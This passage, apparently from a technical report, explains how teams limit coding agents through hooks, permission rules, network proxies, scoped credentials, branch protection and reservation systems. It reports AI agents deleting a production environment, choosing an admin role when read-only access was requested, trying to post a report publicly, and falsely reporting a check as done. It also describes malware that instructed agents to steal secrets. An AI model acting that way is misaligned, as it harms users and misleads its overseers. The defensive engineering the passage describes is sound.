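The guidelines alone helped agents read the right files but made several other faults more common. In smolagents, the share of failed tasks rose from 32.1% to 44.0%, and unrequested deletions rose from 3.3% to 5.0%. In OpenHands, unwanted changes to a function's existing content rose from 16.9% to 18.6%.

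Do and colleagues think this happened because the guidelines called for precise edits but the agents had only general tools. An agent meant to change one function might have to rewrite the whole file. The extra caution may also have disrupted ways of editing the model had already learned. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but the results with the tools support it. In smolagents, the five tools without guidelines cut unwanted changes to existing function content from 11.9% to 4.7%.

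Too many tools also caused trouble. With all five available, smolagents failed 52.6% of its tasks. In one example, the agent only needed to delete files, but it used the function-writing tool to create a program for the job and repeated the mistake until it ran out of steps. The selector is supposed to prevent this. Do and colleagues didn't test all the guidelines and tools together without the selector, so it is unclear how much of CODE-KIT's improvement comes from selection.

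An agent in OpenHands can ignore CODE-KIT's narrow tools because the general file editor and the shell remain available. OpenHands still changed existing files without being asked in 10.1% of attempts, down from 15.2%.

The researchers also tested Progent, which enforces permissions on tool calls. For example, their rules allowed changes only to the target file in code-generation tasks and forbade changing or deleting files in system tasks. They didn't report Progent's rates for creating, changing or deleting files. On the other eight measures, the average fell from about 15.6% to 14.9% in smolagents and from 21.4% to 17.1% in OpenHands. These permissions can't stop a bad edit inside an allowed file, so a tool that changes only one function is more useful there.

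### Moving conventions into linters

Many projects already reject certain kinds of code automatically, using linters to find forbidden patterns and type checkers to find values of the wrong type. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) treats repeating rules that these tools already check in AGENTS.md as a mistake, because the repetition lengthens the input and may distract the agent from more important rules.

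*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) goes further and proposes moving as many conventions as possible from prose into these tools. For example, instead of telling agents that an order is always pending, paid or shipped, the shop could define a type with only those three values, and the type checker would reject any other value.

These tools limit an agent only if something, such as a hook or a pre-merge check, blocks code that fails them, and if the agent can't edit the linter's settings. Many linters also let a comment turn off a rule for one line, so the team would have to block or report new comments of that kind.

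Winninger's experiment instead tests whether stricter code is easier to review. It used two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines, one with ordinary conventions and one with strict types, records that can't change after creation, and each module's rules written beside its code. Both contained the same 11 planted flaws. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed one function at a time, with or without information from a program that looks up related definitions.

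| Version | Flaws found without lookup | Flaws found with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Constrained code | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Winninger chose flaws that the automatic rules would miss, so the experiment doesn't show that linters catch such flaws. Without lookup, the three extra flaws found in the constrained code all broke rules documented beside the code. Winninger acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of that placement from that of the other conventions.

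The result also depends on how the reviewer works. In an earlier test with eight flaws and a single pass over each function, the model found five in ordinary code without lookup and only four in constrained code with lookup. Winninger calls the findings preliminary, and they come from one small program and one reviewing model.

### Rules that need judgment

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns developers' corrections into lasting rules. Its simplest checks handle only required fields, word limits and exact values. A language model checks rules that need interpretation. To validate a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, including some where the rule doesn't apply. If it can't validate a reliable check, the rule remains written guidance.

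Custom code can check far more rules than the built-in controls that Yan examined. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 wrote checks for all 823 mandatory project rules in its benchmark. The benchmark deliberately has no checks for another 166 rules that say only what a contributor "should" do, and treating those as absolute would change their meaning.

Even a mandatory rule may be hard to apply to the right code. Suppose the shop requires a new test for every change to pricing. A check that looks for `price` in file names would miss the pricing code in `api/checkout.py`, while one that covers all of `api/` would require tests for unrelated changes.

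Other rules depend on whether a change is correct. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, found that 4.9% of the files with rules about writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass. In the shop's tax example, a program can detect that an agent has changed the expected total in `tests/test_checkout.py`, but the old total was wrong, so a correct repair must change it too. To distinguish a repaired test from a weakened one, the program would need the correct tax for the order. If the shop could supply that figure reliably, it would already have a better test.

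## Restricting commands, network access and merges

The shop's test writer may run the tests, but it has no reason to install packages or push commits. It needs the shell for all three, so withholding the shell would also stop the tests. The harness therefore has to allow or block each command separately. It can't monitor everything a command does once it is running, so access to the network and the main branch needs separate limits.

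### One command and its hook

Suppose the test writer wants a Python library that imitates a payment service, and requests `pip install responses`. Before running the command, Claude Code describes it to every matching hook. Going by the example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook would receive something like this:

```
{
  "cwd": "/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
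  "agent_type": "test-writer",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "pip install responses" }
}
```

The `agent_type` field identifies the agent that made the call, so one script could apply a different list to each of the shop's agents. For the test writer alone, a short Python script is enough:

```
import json, sys

ALLOWED = {"python -m pytest tests", "npm test"}

try:
    call = json.load(sys.stdin)
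    permitted = call["tool_input"]["command"] in ALLOWED
except Exception:
    permitted = False

if not permitted:
    print("Only the two test commands are allowed. "
          "Report any missing package.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

`pip install responses` isn't on the list, so the script ends with exit code 2. Claude Code then blocks the command and passes the model the error message, which includes instructions for what to do instead.

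Other results have different effects:

| Result of the hook | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | Continues to the permission rules |
| Exit code 0, with a "deny" decision in JSON | Blocks the command |
| Exit code 2 | Blocks the command |
| Any other exit code | Reports an error and continues |
| A web server that acts as the hook times out or returns an error | Continues |

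The fourth row is easy to get wrong because programs conventionally return 1 when they fail. A Python script that crashes returns 1, so without the `try` block, unexpected input would crash the script and the hook would not block Claude Code's action. The last row matters to a company that runs one policy server for all its developers, because if that server goes down, its rules stop applying everywhere.

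The `try` block won't run if Python itself is missing. According to the third-party site claude.nagdy.me, Claude Code has had an `onFailure` setting since version 2.1.295, and the value `block` makes a failed hook stop the action.

A hook can also fail without reporting an error. *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* (Palencia, Wotherspoon and Patel, 2026) gives an example hook for Google's harness that looks for passwords and keys in text an agent is about to write. The script extracts the text with a program called `jq`. If `jq` isn't installed, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing and returns "allow". A team should break its hooks on purpose, for example by removing a program they need, and check that the harness still refuses the command.

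### The rules after the hook

Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks its deny and ask rules even if a hook returns "allow" for a command. It checks deny rules first, so an allow rule can't make an exception to one. If a developer denies `git *` and allows `git status`, Claude Code still blocks `git status`.

Other harnesses check rules in a different order. According to Docker's documentation, its harness checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If a team allows `git *` but sets an ask rule for `git push *`, Claude Code would ask before pushing, while Docker's harness would push without asking because the allow rule matches first.

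A single line can also contain several commands. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes a sensible approach, in which the harness splits the line into separate commands. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any of them, but an allow rule applies only if the rules allow all of them. Otherwise a line that starts with a permitted `npm test` could also run a forbidden command.

When several hooks apply to the same tool call, Claude Code runs them in parallel. A developer writing as rulestack reports in *On Claude Code 2.1.319, one hook's defer erased another hook's ask* that one hook requested human approval, another deferred the decision, and the command ran without an approval prompt. The prompt returned in version 2.1.322. This is one developer's report, but it is a reason to put an agent's command rules in one hook and have that hook refuse forbidden commands outright.

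### Rules for the test writer

The hook suits a test writer that runs as a subagent, since permission rules in the settings apply to every agent in the session. If the test writer has its own session, the developer can use settings and needs no script:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk",
    "allow": [
      "Edit(tests/**)",
      "Bash(python -m pytest tests)",
      "Bash(npm test)"
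    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(pip install *)",
      "Bash(npm install *)",
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

These rules give the following results:

| Command | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `python -m pytest tests` | Allow | Runs |
| `pip install responses` | Deny | Refused |
| `npm test && git push origin main` | Deny, for the second part | Refused |
| `npm ci` | None | Refused, because of `dontAsk` |

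`npm ci` also installs packages, but whoever wrote the deny list overlooked it. The command fails only because `dontAsk` mode blocks anything without an allow rule. The developer has to set that mode explicitly. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. That model might well allow `npm ci`, since installing a project's packages is usually harmless.

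The deny list is still useful with `dontAsk` because it overrides approvals that the developer gave earlier. A permission prompt for a shell command usually offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code then saves an allow rule for all future sessions in that repository, including those in worktrees. If a developer once saved `pip install *` while working with the backend agent, the test writer's deny rule still blocks it. A saved rule for `python *` is worse, because it lets the test writer run any Python program, and no deny rule here prevents that.

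### Allowlists and blocklists for commands

The `npm ci` example shows why an allowlist is safer than a deny list for commands. A deny list "cannot block what it does not match", according to course slides from UT Austin, which include one developer's settings with about 20 deny rules against well-known accidents such as deleting the home directory. Checkers that read a command as text can also wrongly predict what the shell will do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026), a survey, reports that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real command blocklists were fragile.

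A blocklist is still useful against accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake usually types the ordinary form of a command. It also takes less work than an allowlist, which interrupts the agent whenever it needs something new. Developers tend to respond to these interruptions by widening the list. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive.

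Even a narrow allowlist permits more than it seems to, because an allowed command can run code that the agent wrote. `npm test` runs whatever command `web/package.json` defines as the test, and the frontend agent may be able to edit that file. The test writer runs tests that it wrote itself. A test is a program, so once the harness has approved `python -m pytest tests`, a test could install a package or contact a server.

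### Asking a human

An ask rule holds a command until a person decides whether to allow it. This makes it an enforced limit, but how well it works depends on that person's judgment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the rate was 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention.

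Anthropic therefore ran a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.)

| | Testers | Auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
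| Stopped when the other didn't | 6 | 800 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, but fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers with a real project. Both are reasons to doubt the exact gap between 13.6% and 89%, though only a very large bias could reverse it. The published results also omit how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters more because a classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%.

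Adding the human to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, and 110 would still have gone through.

Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

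Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into recordings of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed and Anthropic never saw.

The classifier checks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A change to a test by the backend agent is none of these, so the shop can't rely on the classifier to keep its agents in their roles. But Claude Code still applies permission rules before the classifier in auto mode. It sets aside only very broad allow rules, such as the one for all Python commands, so that those commands reach the classifier.

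When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An agent that works overnight will probably have to wait until morning.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't measure how well users spot danger. Still, the difference suggests that the shop should settle routine commands by rule and ask its developers about the few decisions that deserve thought, such as adding a dependency or merging a branch.

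### Which servers an agent can reach

A network limit also applies to programs that an approved command starts. If the test writer's sandbox has no network access, which is the default for commands in Codex, a test can't upload the shop's files or download a package.

Some agents need to reach a few servers. For example, the backend agent's tests might call the practice version of a payment service at `sandbox.payments.example`. The agent's sandbox can block every connection except one to a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy refuses any request to a server whose name isn't on the agent's allowlist.

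Filtering by server name is coarse because, with an encrypted connection, an ordinary proxy sees which server the agent contacts but not what it sends. This is a problem with sites where anyone can publish. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A network allowlist would also have blocked it, unless the company had allowed the site because it kept its own repositories there.

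A check has to look at the destination within a site to tell a private repository from a public one there. Auto mode now does this for pushes and pull requests. A proxy can also decrypt the traffic and check the method and address of each request. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, which confines browser agents at the request level on the grounds that any change to a website has to reach its server as a request.

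Such lists take effort to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The shop could keep its list short by storing a local copy of approved packages, which the agents could install without reaching the public registry.

### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

An agent that runs under a developer's account usually gets the developer's credentials too. The Japanese technology site @IT says these can include cloud logins, tokens for the CI system and connections to production databases. It describes an engineer at Amazon Web Services who used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting tool. Kiro had an operator's permissions and tried to fix the bug by deleting and rebuilding the production environment, which took the tool down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions.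 A credential that could only read production data would have prevented the deletion, whatever fix Kiro chose.

@IT also describes an attack through Nx, a tool for managing large repositories. The attackers needed only an AI agent that could read its user's secrets. Malicious code told the agents on developers' machines to search for GitHub tokens and SSH keys, then sent out what they found.

The shop should therefore give each agent its own account. The backend agent's account could open pull requests but not change the repository's settings, and the reviewer's could only read and comment. No agent may run `git push` under the shop's table, so the harness can push each agent's branch under that agent's account. Git lets anyone put any author name on a commit, so the account that pushed the branch is better evidence of where a change came from.

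Separate accounts don't help much if each has too many rights. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An agent that can create credentials can give them too many rights, so a human or a fixed program should create them instead.

Credentials should also expire. GitHub, for example, issues registered apps tokens that last one hour and can be limited to particular repositories and permissions. If such a token ends up in a log, it will soon be useless. But an hour can be much longer than a task takes. Rashidi calls a permission that outlasts its subtask "lingering authority" and describes a system, PORTICO, that revokes each token as soon as the subtask ends.

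There is little research on these controls for coding agents. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, two are mainly about identity and credentials, and one is about limits on outgoing network traffic. The case for these controls rests largely on ordinary security practice.

### A proxy that holds the secrets

Even a short-lived key can leak if the agent can read it. The proxy can keep the key and add it to requests after they leave the sandbox. When the backend agent's test contacts the payment service:

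1. The test sends a request without a key.
2. The proxy identifies the agent from the connection, not from a name in the request.
3. It checks the server, the method and the address against the backend agent's list.
4. It adds the payment key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. It removes the key from the reply if the service has repeated it, and returns the rest.

The agent never has the key, so a planted instruction can't make it print or upload the key. But the agent can still use the key for anything the proxy permits, which is the confused deputy problem again. For example, if the payment key can issue refunds and the proxy checks only the server's name, the agent can issue refunds.

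The proxy has its own ways to fail:

| Failure | Consequence | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The list permits too many operations | The proxy adds the key to a harmful request | List methods and addresses, and use a key with few rights |
| The service redirects a request | The proxy may send the key to another server | Check the new destination before adding the key |
| Another agent uses the same connection | It gets the backend agent's access | Give each sandbox its own connection |
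| The proxy logs whole requests | Its logs contain the keys | Leave keys out of the logs |
| The proxy stops working | Tests fail, or bypass the proxy if direct connections are open | Keep direct connections blocked |
| Someone breaks into the proxy | They get every agent's keys at once | Run it outside the agents' sandboxes and keep its keys short-lived |

To add a key to an encrypted request, the proxy must first decrypt the request, so the programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate. Some reject it, and a developer may then be tempted to give the agent the key directly.

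### Protecting the main branch

A change made in the sandbox doesn't harm the released shop until it reaches the main branch. GitHub and similar services can block direct pushes to that branch. Changes then have to arrive as pull requests, which are proposals to merge, and the service blocks the merge until certain conditions are met. The service checks these conditions on its own computers, so agents can't interfere with the check unless their accounts have administrative rights.

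One condition is an approval from someone responsible for the changed files. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns them:

```
*           @shop/developers
/tests/     @shop/test-owners
/infra/     @shop/operations
/.claude/   @shop/operations
/.github/   @shop/operations
```

The last matching line determines the owners, so the backend agent's change to `tests/test_checkout.py` in the tax example would need approval from one of the test owners. GitHub reads the owners from the branch the change would merge into, so the agent can't appoint new owners in the same pull request.

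The last line protects the files that define the automatic checks. GitHub often runs the version of a check in the pull request, so an agent that could change one of these files unnoticed might replace the tests with a command that always succeeds.

Owner rules apply to a path regardless of who made the change, so the test writer's pull requests need the same approval as the backend agent's. This could mean a lot of reviewing. The shop could add a required check that compares the changed files with what the permissions table allows for the account that pushed the branch. The backend agent's change to a test would then fail the check, and the owners would only have to review the test writer's work.

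GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but it can only compare accounts. If the backend agent has its own account and the reviewing agent uses the developer's login, the reviewing agent could approve the change in the developer's name, and GitHub would count this as a human review. An account could also add a commit to somebody else's pull request and then approve the result. GitHub has a setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, and another that cancels approvals when new commits arrive. The shop needs both, and it has to apply the rules to administrators, who could otherwise bypass them.

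Giving the reviewer a separate account doesn't make its approval equivalent to a person's. Koch proposes fixing in advance what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test can't show that a human authorized a change, and a language model's review can't show that someone independent of the team checked it. Starting the reviewer with a fresh context may make it less inclined to agree with the author, but if both agents use the same model, they may still miss the same faults. In Koch's design, conflicting results also leave a claim unproven until someone resolves the conflict, for example when the tests pass on one run and fail on another.

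### Rel(AI)Build's phase gates

By the time of the merge, several agents may have built on a bad decision. Madatha's Rel(AI)Build divides work on a feature into phases, with a gate at the end of each. A program tracks the current phase and decides whether the next can begin, without relying on a language model's judgment.

Suppose the shop is adding gift cards, and the agents want to finish the phase in which they write the code. The gate goes through conditions like these:

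1. The earlier phases are complete, so nobody has skipped the design.
2. The orchestrator has recorded that it delegated the work as required, including a review.
3. A scan of the changes finds none of the commands or paths on Rel(AI)Build's blocklist.

The phase stays open if the review is missing from the record or the scan finds something. The trace of requirements and files is further evidence, though the agents fill it in themselves.

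The gate can verify that a review is on record, but not that the reviewer read or understood the code. A reviewer that replies "looks good" to everything would meet the review requirement. A clean scan is also limited evidence. It shows only that the changes contain no pattern on the scanner's list, so code that lets customers spend a gift card twice would pass.

The record may be unreliable. The agents call the programs that record delegations and request the next phase, and Rel(AI)Build keeps its records as files in the project's `docs/` directory. An agent that can write there might be able to add a record of a review that never took place, unless something protects the log's integrity. The shop's agents have no write access to `docs/`, so the recording program would have to run outside their sandboxes.

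An agent that never asks to advance from an open phase can presumably keep editing files, since the harness carries out the edits. Madatha tested the mechanisms on sets of 10 to 20 planted violations and found that they enforced their rules, but hasn't measured whether teams that use the gates produce better software.

The shop could make the gates harder to avoid by running Rel(AI)Build's command-line program in CI and having GitHub require it to succeed before every merge into the protected main branch. An agent that skipped a phase could still write the code, but the code wouldn't reach the main branch until the missing review was on record.

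## Reserving parts of the codebase while agents work in parallel

When directory rules allow two agents to work in `api/`, a developer can still separate them by reserving code for one agent at a time. A reservation can cover a whole directory for the length of a project or a few lines for one task. Whether this is worth the effort depends partly on how often parallel agents conflict.

### How often pull requests collide

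Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five products, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. In July, the researchers reported merging one such pair from each of 747 repositories. Of the 716 pairs they could test, 167 conflicted, meaning Git couldn't combine the changes by itself.

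| Source of the two pull requests | Pairs tested | Conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% |
| Two different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% |

The 19.8% figure is more useful because 99.5% of all simultaneously open pairs came from a single product. It is the rate for one pair of pull requests. Four pull requests open at once make six pairs, and if each pair conflicted independently at that rate, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 73%.

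Mixing products may explain little of the higher conflict rate for pairs from different products. Three months later, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared the two kinds of pairs in 60 repositories that had both. Mixed pairs conflicted in 26 repositories and same-product pairs in 17, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.078).

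The July study also sorted the 1,646 conflicted files by the type of conflict that Git reported:

| Type | What happened | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Both sides changed the same part of a file | 57.6% |
| Modify/delete | One side changed a file that the other deleted | 26.8% |
| Add/add | Both sides created a file with the same name but different content | 15.1% |

Conflicting pairs averaged about ten conflicted files each, so a few very large merges could account for much of this. Still, reserving lines within existing files wouldn't prevent every conflict, so agents would also need rules for who may create or delete a file.

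These figures leave out some collisions. Two changes can merge without a conflict and still break the program, for example when one agent adds a required parameter to a function and another adds a call that omits it. Agents may also duplicate each other's work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) points out that an abandoned duplicate never becomes a pull request, so studies of pull requests can't count it.

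### Conflicts without a shared file

In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had no changed file in common. This sounds impossible, but it follows from how Git merges branches:

1. On Monday, the shop's backend agent starts a branch and edits `api/orders.py`.
2. On Tuesday, a developer changes the same lines of that file on the main branch.
3. On Wednesday, the frontend agent starts a branch from the updated main branch and edits only `web/orders.ts`.
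4. Someone tries to merge the two agents' branches. Git compares both with the last commit they share, which is Monday's. The frontend branch contains Tuesday's change, so Git finds two new versions of the same lines in `api/orders.py`.

The frontend agent's pull request lists only `web/orders.ts` because GitHub compares it with Wednesday's starting point. A check that compares the two lists of files finds no overlap.

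To test this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to apply each pair's own changes to the last commit that the two branches shared. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed for various reasons, so they neither support nor contradict the explanation. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the old branches would have conflicted with the main branch anyway, as the backend agent's would in the example.

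Reserving `api/` for the backend agent wouldn't have helped here, since the frontend agent never touched it. The shop should instead bring old branches up to date before merging them. It can also run a trial merge of every pair of open branches. The researchers recommend this over trying to predict conflicts, because each trial took a median of only 0.02 seconds in their logs.

Comparing file lists is also a poor way to find duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% changed no files in common. To keep two agents from doing the same job, the orchestrator has to reserve the task as well as the files.

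### CooperBench: two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could avoid these problems by talking to each other. Each of its 652 tasks consists of two features for the same open-source library. Two agents each build one feature in their own copy of the code, and they can exchange messages. They succeed if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

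In January, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks that involved building two features. A single agent that built both succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, which suggests that larger teams do worse.

The researchers chose features that affect the same code, and the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The penalty is therefore not an estimate for work that a team has divided sensibly.

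Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed the values their code should use.

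Agents also broke their promises. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the check as done, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't verify the report because each agent could see only its own copy of the code.

Later results show that the penalty depends heavily on how the two agents work together. In May, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5, including some from a set-up in which one agent leads and combines both agents' changes. In September, *Relic* (2026) compared its own system for organizing agents with the benchmark's standard pair of agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks.

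| Date | Model | One agent | Two agents, standard set-up | Two agents, more structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | About 25% | Not tested |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| September | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The standard set-up in May let the agents share their work through Git, which may explain part of the smaller gap. This set-up also caused a new problem in 32% of the pairs, where the agents copied each other's changes until both had identical code with only one feature left.

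A stronger model alone evidently doesn't remove the penalty, since the standard pair with Claude Opus 4.6 still did half as well as one agent. More structure did remove it in both later tests, but the gain over a single agent was only about five percentage points. In May, the team with a leader was also slower, taking a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, against 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent.

That team also had a shared list where agents claimed tasks. Without the list, success fell from 31 of 50 tasks to 20 of 48. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that even a simple form of reservation helps.

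### What a worktree separates

In Claude Code, a developer can keep a subagent's unfinished edits apart from other agents' work by adding `isolation: worktree` to its definition. The subagent then always starts in a temporary worktree, which Claude Code deletes afterwards if the subagent changed nothing.

All worktrees of a repository share its `.git` directory, including its list of stashes. Of the commands that caused trouble in the Bun port, `git reset --hard` discards changes only in the worktree where an agent runs it, but one agent's `git stash pop` could still restore another agent's changes in the wrong worktree. Worktrees separate only files, so two agents' tests could also interfere by using the same local database.

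Anthropic's current rules have some consequences that a developer might not expect:

| Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A new worktree starts from the remote's default branch | The agent doesn't see the developer's unmerged work unless `worktree.baseRef` is set to `head` |
| It contains only files that Git tracks | Files such as `.env` are missing unless `.worktreeinclude` lists them |
| The subagent takes its starting instructions from the main conversation | A different CLAUDE.md on the worktree's branch has no effect at the start |

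Claude Code also tries to keep the agent from changing the main copy of the files. It blocks edit-tool calls that name a path there, commands that would run there, and commands that point Git at it. It also refuses a shell command when it can't tell from the text whether Git would stay inside the worktree. But none of these checks tracks which files a command writes. As with path checks, an agent can still use `cp` to overwrite a file in the main copy unless a permission rule or sandbox stops it.

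Another exception involves agent teams, an experimental feature in which several sessions work together. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), any subagent Claude names while this feature is on joins the team. It then has no worktree unless the call that starts it specifies isolation. Claude often names subagents without being told to, so a developer who turns on teams could end up with several agents editing the same set of files.

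Worktrees only postpone conflicts until the merge, so somebody still has to divide the work.

### How developers divide the work

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft Research about running several coding sessions at once. The most common number of sessions was three. Eleven of the 14 split the work by module or task so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, and some of them also used branches or worktrees. Two kept agents in separate projects, and one accepted overlap and resolved the conflicts later.

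One participant found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing it in sequence would have. Anthropic's course page *parallel sessions and subagents* advises developers to run tasks in parallel only if they touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another in one session.

It is hard to know in advance which files a task will need. ParallelPilot, a tool built by Long and colleagues, uses a language model to read the tickets and the code and draw up a schedule. In their example, the model identifies that adding pages to a list of tickets and exporting that list both require changes to `tickets.py`, so it recommends doing one after the other. It also identifies tasks that depend on others, such as writing tests for a feature that doesn't exist yet.

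In a study with 16 developers, participants completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot than with their usual set-up. The tasks were short. The tool also includes a dashboard and session summaries, so its schedule may account for only part of the gain. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents.

If the agent exporting the list edits a file that the model didn't predict, ParallelPilot's schedule doesn't stop it. The same is true of a written reservation in a task message, such as Soldani's example of a brief that names one file for the agent to write "and nothing else".

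Planning ahead seems to work better than warning agents once they collide. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in its own test scenarios, planning gave better results than warnings or no coordination, and a vague warning was about as effective as no warning. If software refuses an edit because another agent has reserved the code, the error message should probably name that agent and the exact lines.

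### Claim Plane: a reservation for one task

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, July 2026), a single-author preprint with a working prototype, describes a system that enforces such reservations. Before an agent starts coding, a person or a model fills in a change intent, which states what the agent intends to change. Ordinary code then determines whether the agent may proceed, without calling a language model.

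Suppose the shop adds a file, `shared/order.json`, that defines the fields of an order for both the server and the web pages. A developer gives the backend and frontend agents permission to edit it. The two agents then get these tasks:

| Part of the intent | Backend agent | Frontend agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Accept gift cards | Let customers choose a delivery date |
| Starting commit | `4f2a91c` | `4f2a91c` |
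| Committed operations | Write `api/checkout.py` and lines 12–20 of `shared/order.json` | Write `web/checkout.ts` |
| Contingent operations | None | Write lines 12–14 and 30–34 of `shared/order.json` |

Committed operations are changes the agent expects to make, and Claim Plane reserves them immediately. Contingent operations are changes the agent might need. Claim Plane doesn't reserve these at first, and it treats the lines they would change as ones the agent only reads until the agent tries to write to them.

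Claim Plane compares each new intent with those of all the active agents. In simplified form, the admission rule is:

admit(*I*) if safe(*I*, *J*) for every active intent *J*, and the dependencies between intents contain no cycle

Two intents are safe together if they don't overlap, or if they overlap in a way that Claim Plane can control. For example, it lets two agents write in the same file if they have declared separate lines, and later checks that their changes stayed within those lines. If both agents declare lines 12–20, it makes one wait or requires a new plan. When it can't tell whether two writes overlap safely, it refuses.

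Here the frontend agent has committed only to a file in `web/`, so both agents can start.

### When the frontend agent needs the schema

The frontend agent now tries to add a delivery date at line 30. Claim Plane has to promote this contingent operation to a committed one before the write can go ahead:

1. It finds the contingent operation that covers the line.
2. It narrows the claim to what the agent actually wants to change.
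3. It prepares a new version of the intent with that change among the committed operations.
4. It compares the new version with all active intents.
5. If the result is safe, it saves the new version and allows the write. Otherwise it keeps the old version and refuses.

Claim Plane does this in one indivisible transaction, so two agents can't both claim the same line at the same moment. The outcome depends on where the frontend agent tries to write:

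| Lines | In the frontend agent's intent? | Has the backend agent claimed them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34, delivery | Yes, as contingent | No | Promotion succeeds, and both agents keep working |
| 12–14, payment | Yes, as contingent | Yes | Promotion fails, and Claim Plane refuses the write |
| 3, list of required fields | No | No | Claim Plane refuses the write immediately |

The refusal at line 3 is a nuisance. No other agent needs the line, and a required delivery date can't work without it, but whoever wrote the intent forgot to include it.

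Line numbers shift when an agent inserts text, so Claim Plane translates each edit back to the line numbers of the starting commit before checking it. If the backend agent adds ten lines at line 12 of its own copy, its claim still covers the same lines of the original.

Code on separate lines can still be interdependent. Suppose the frontend agent's page displays the payment fields, and the agent's intent declares them as a dependency. When the backend agent changes those fields, Claim Plane treats the frontend agent's work as stale until somebody updates the intent and Claim Plane admits it again. This could catch a clash that Git would merge without reporting a conflict, but only if the intent declares the dependency.

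### Leases and fencing tokens

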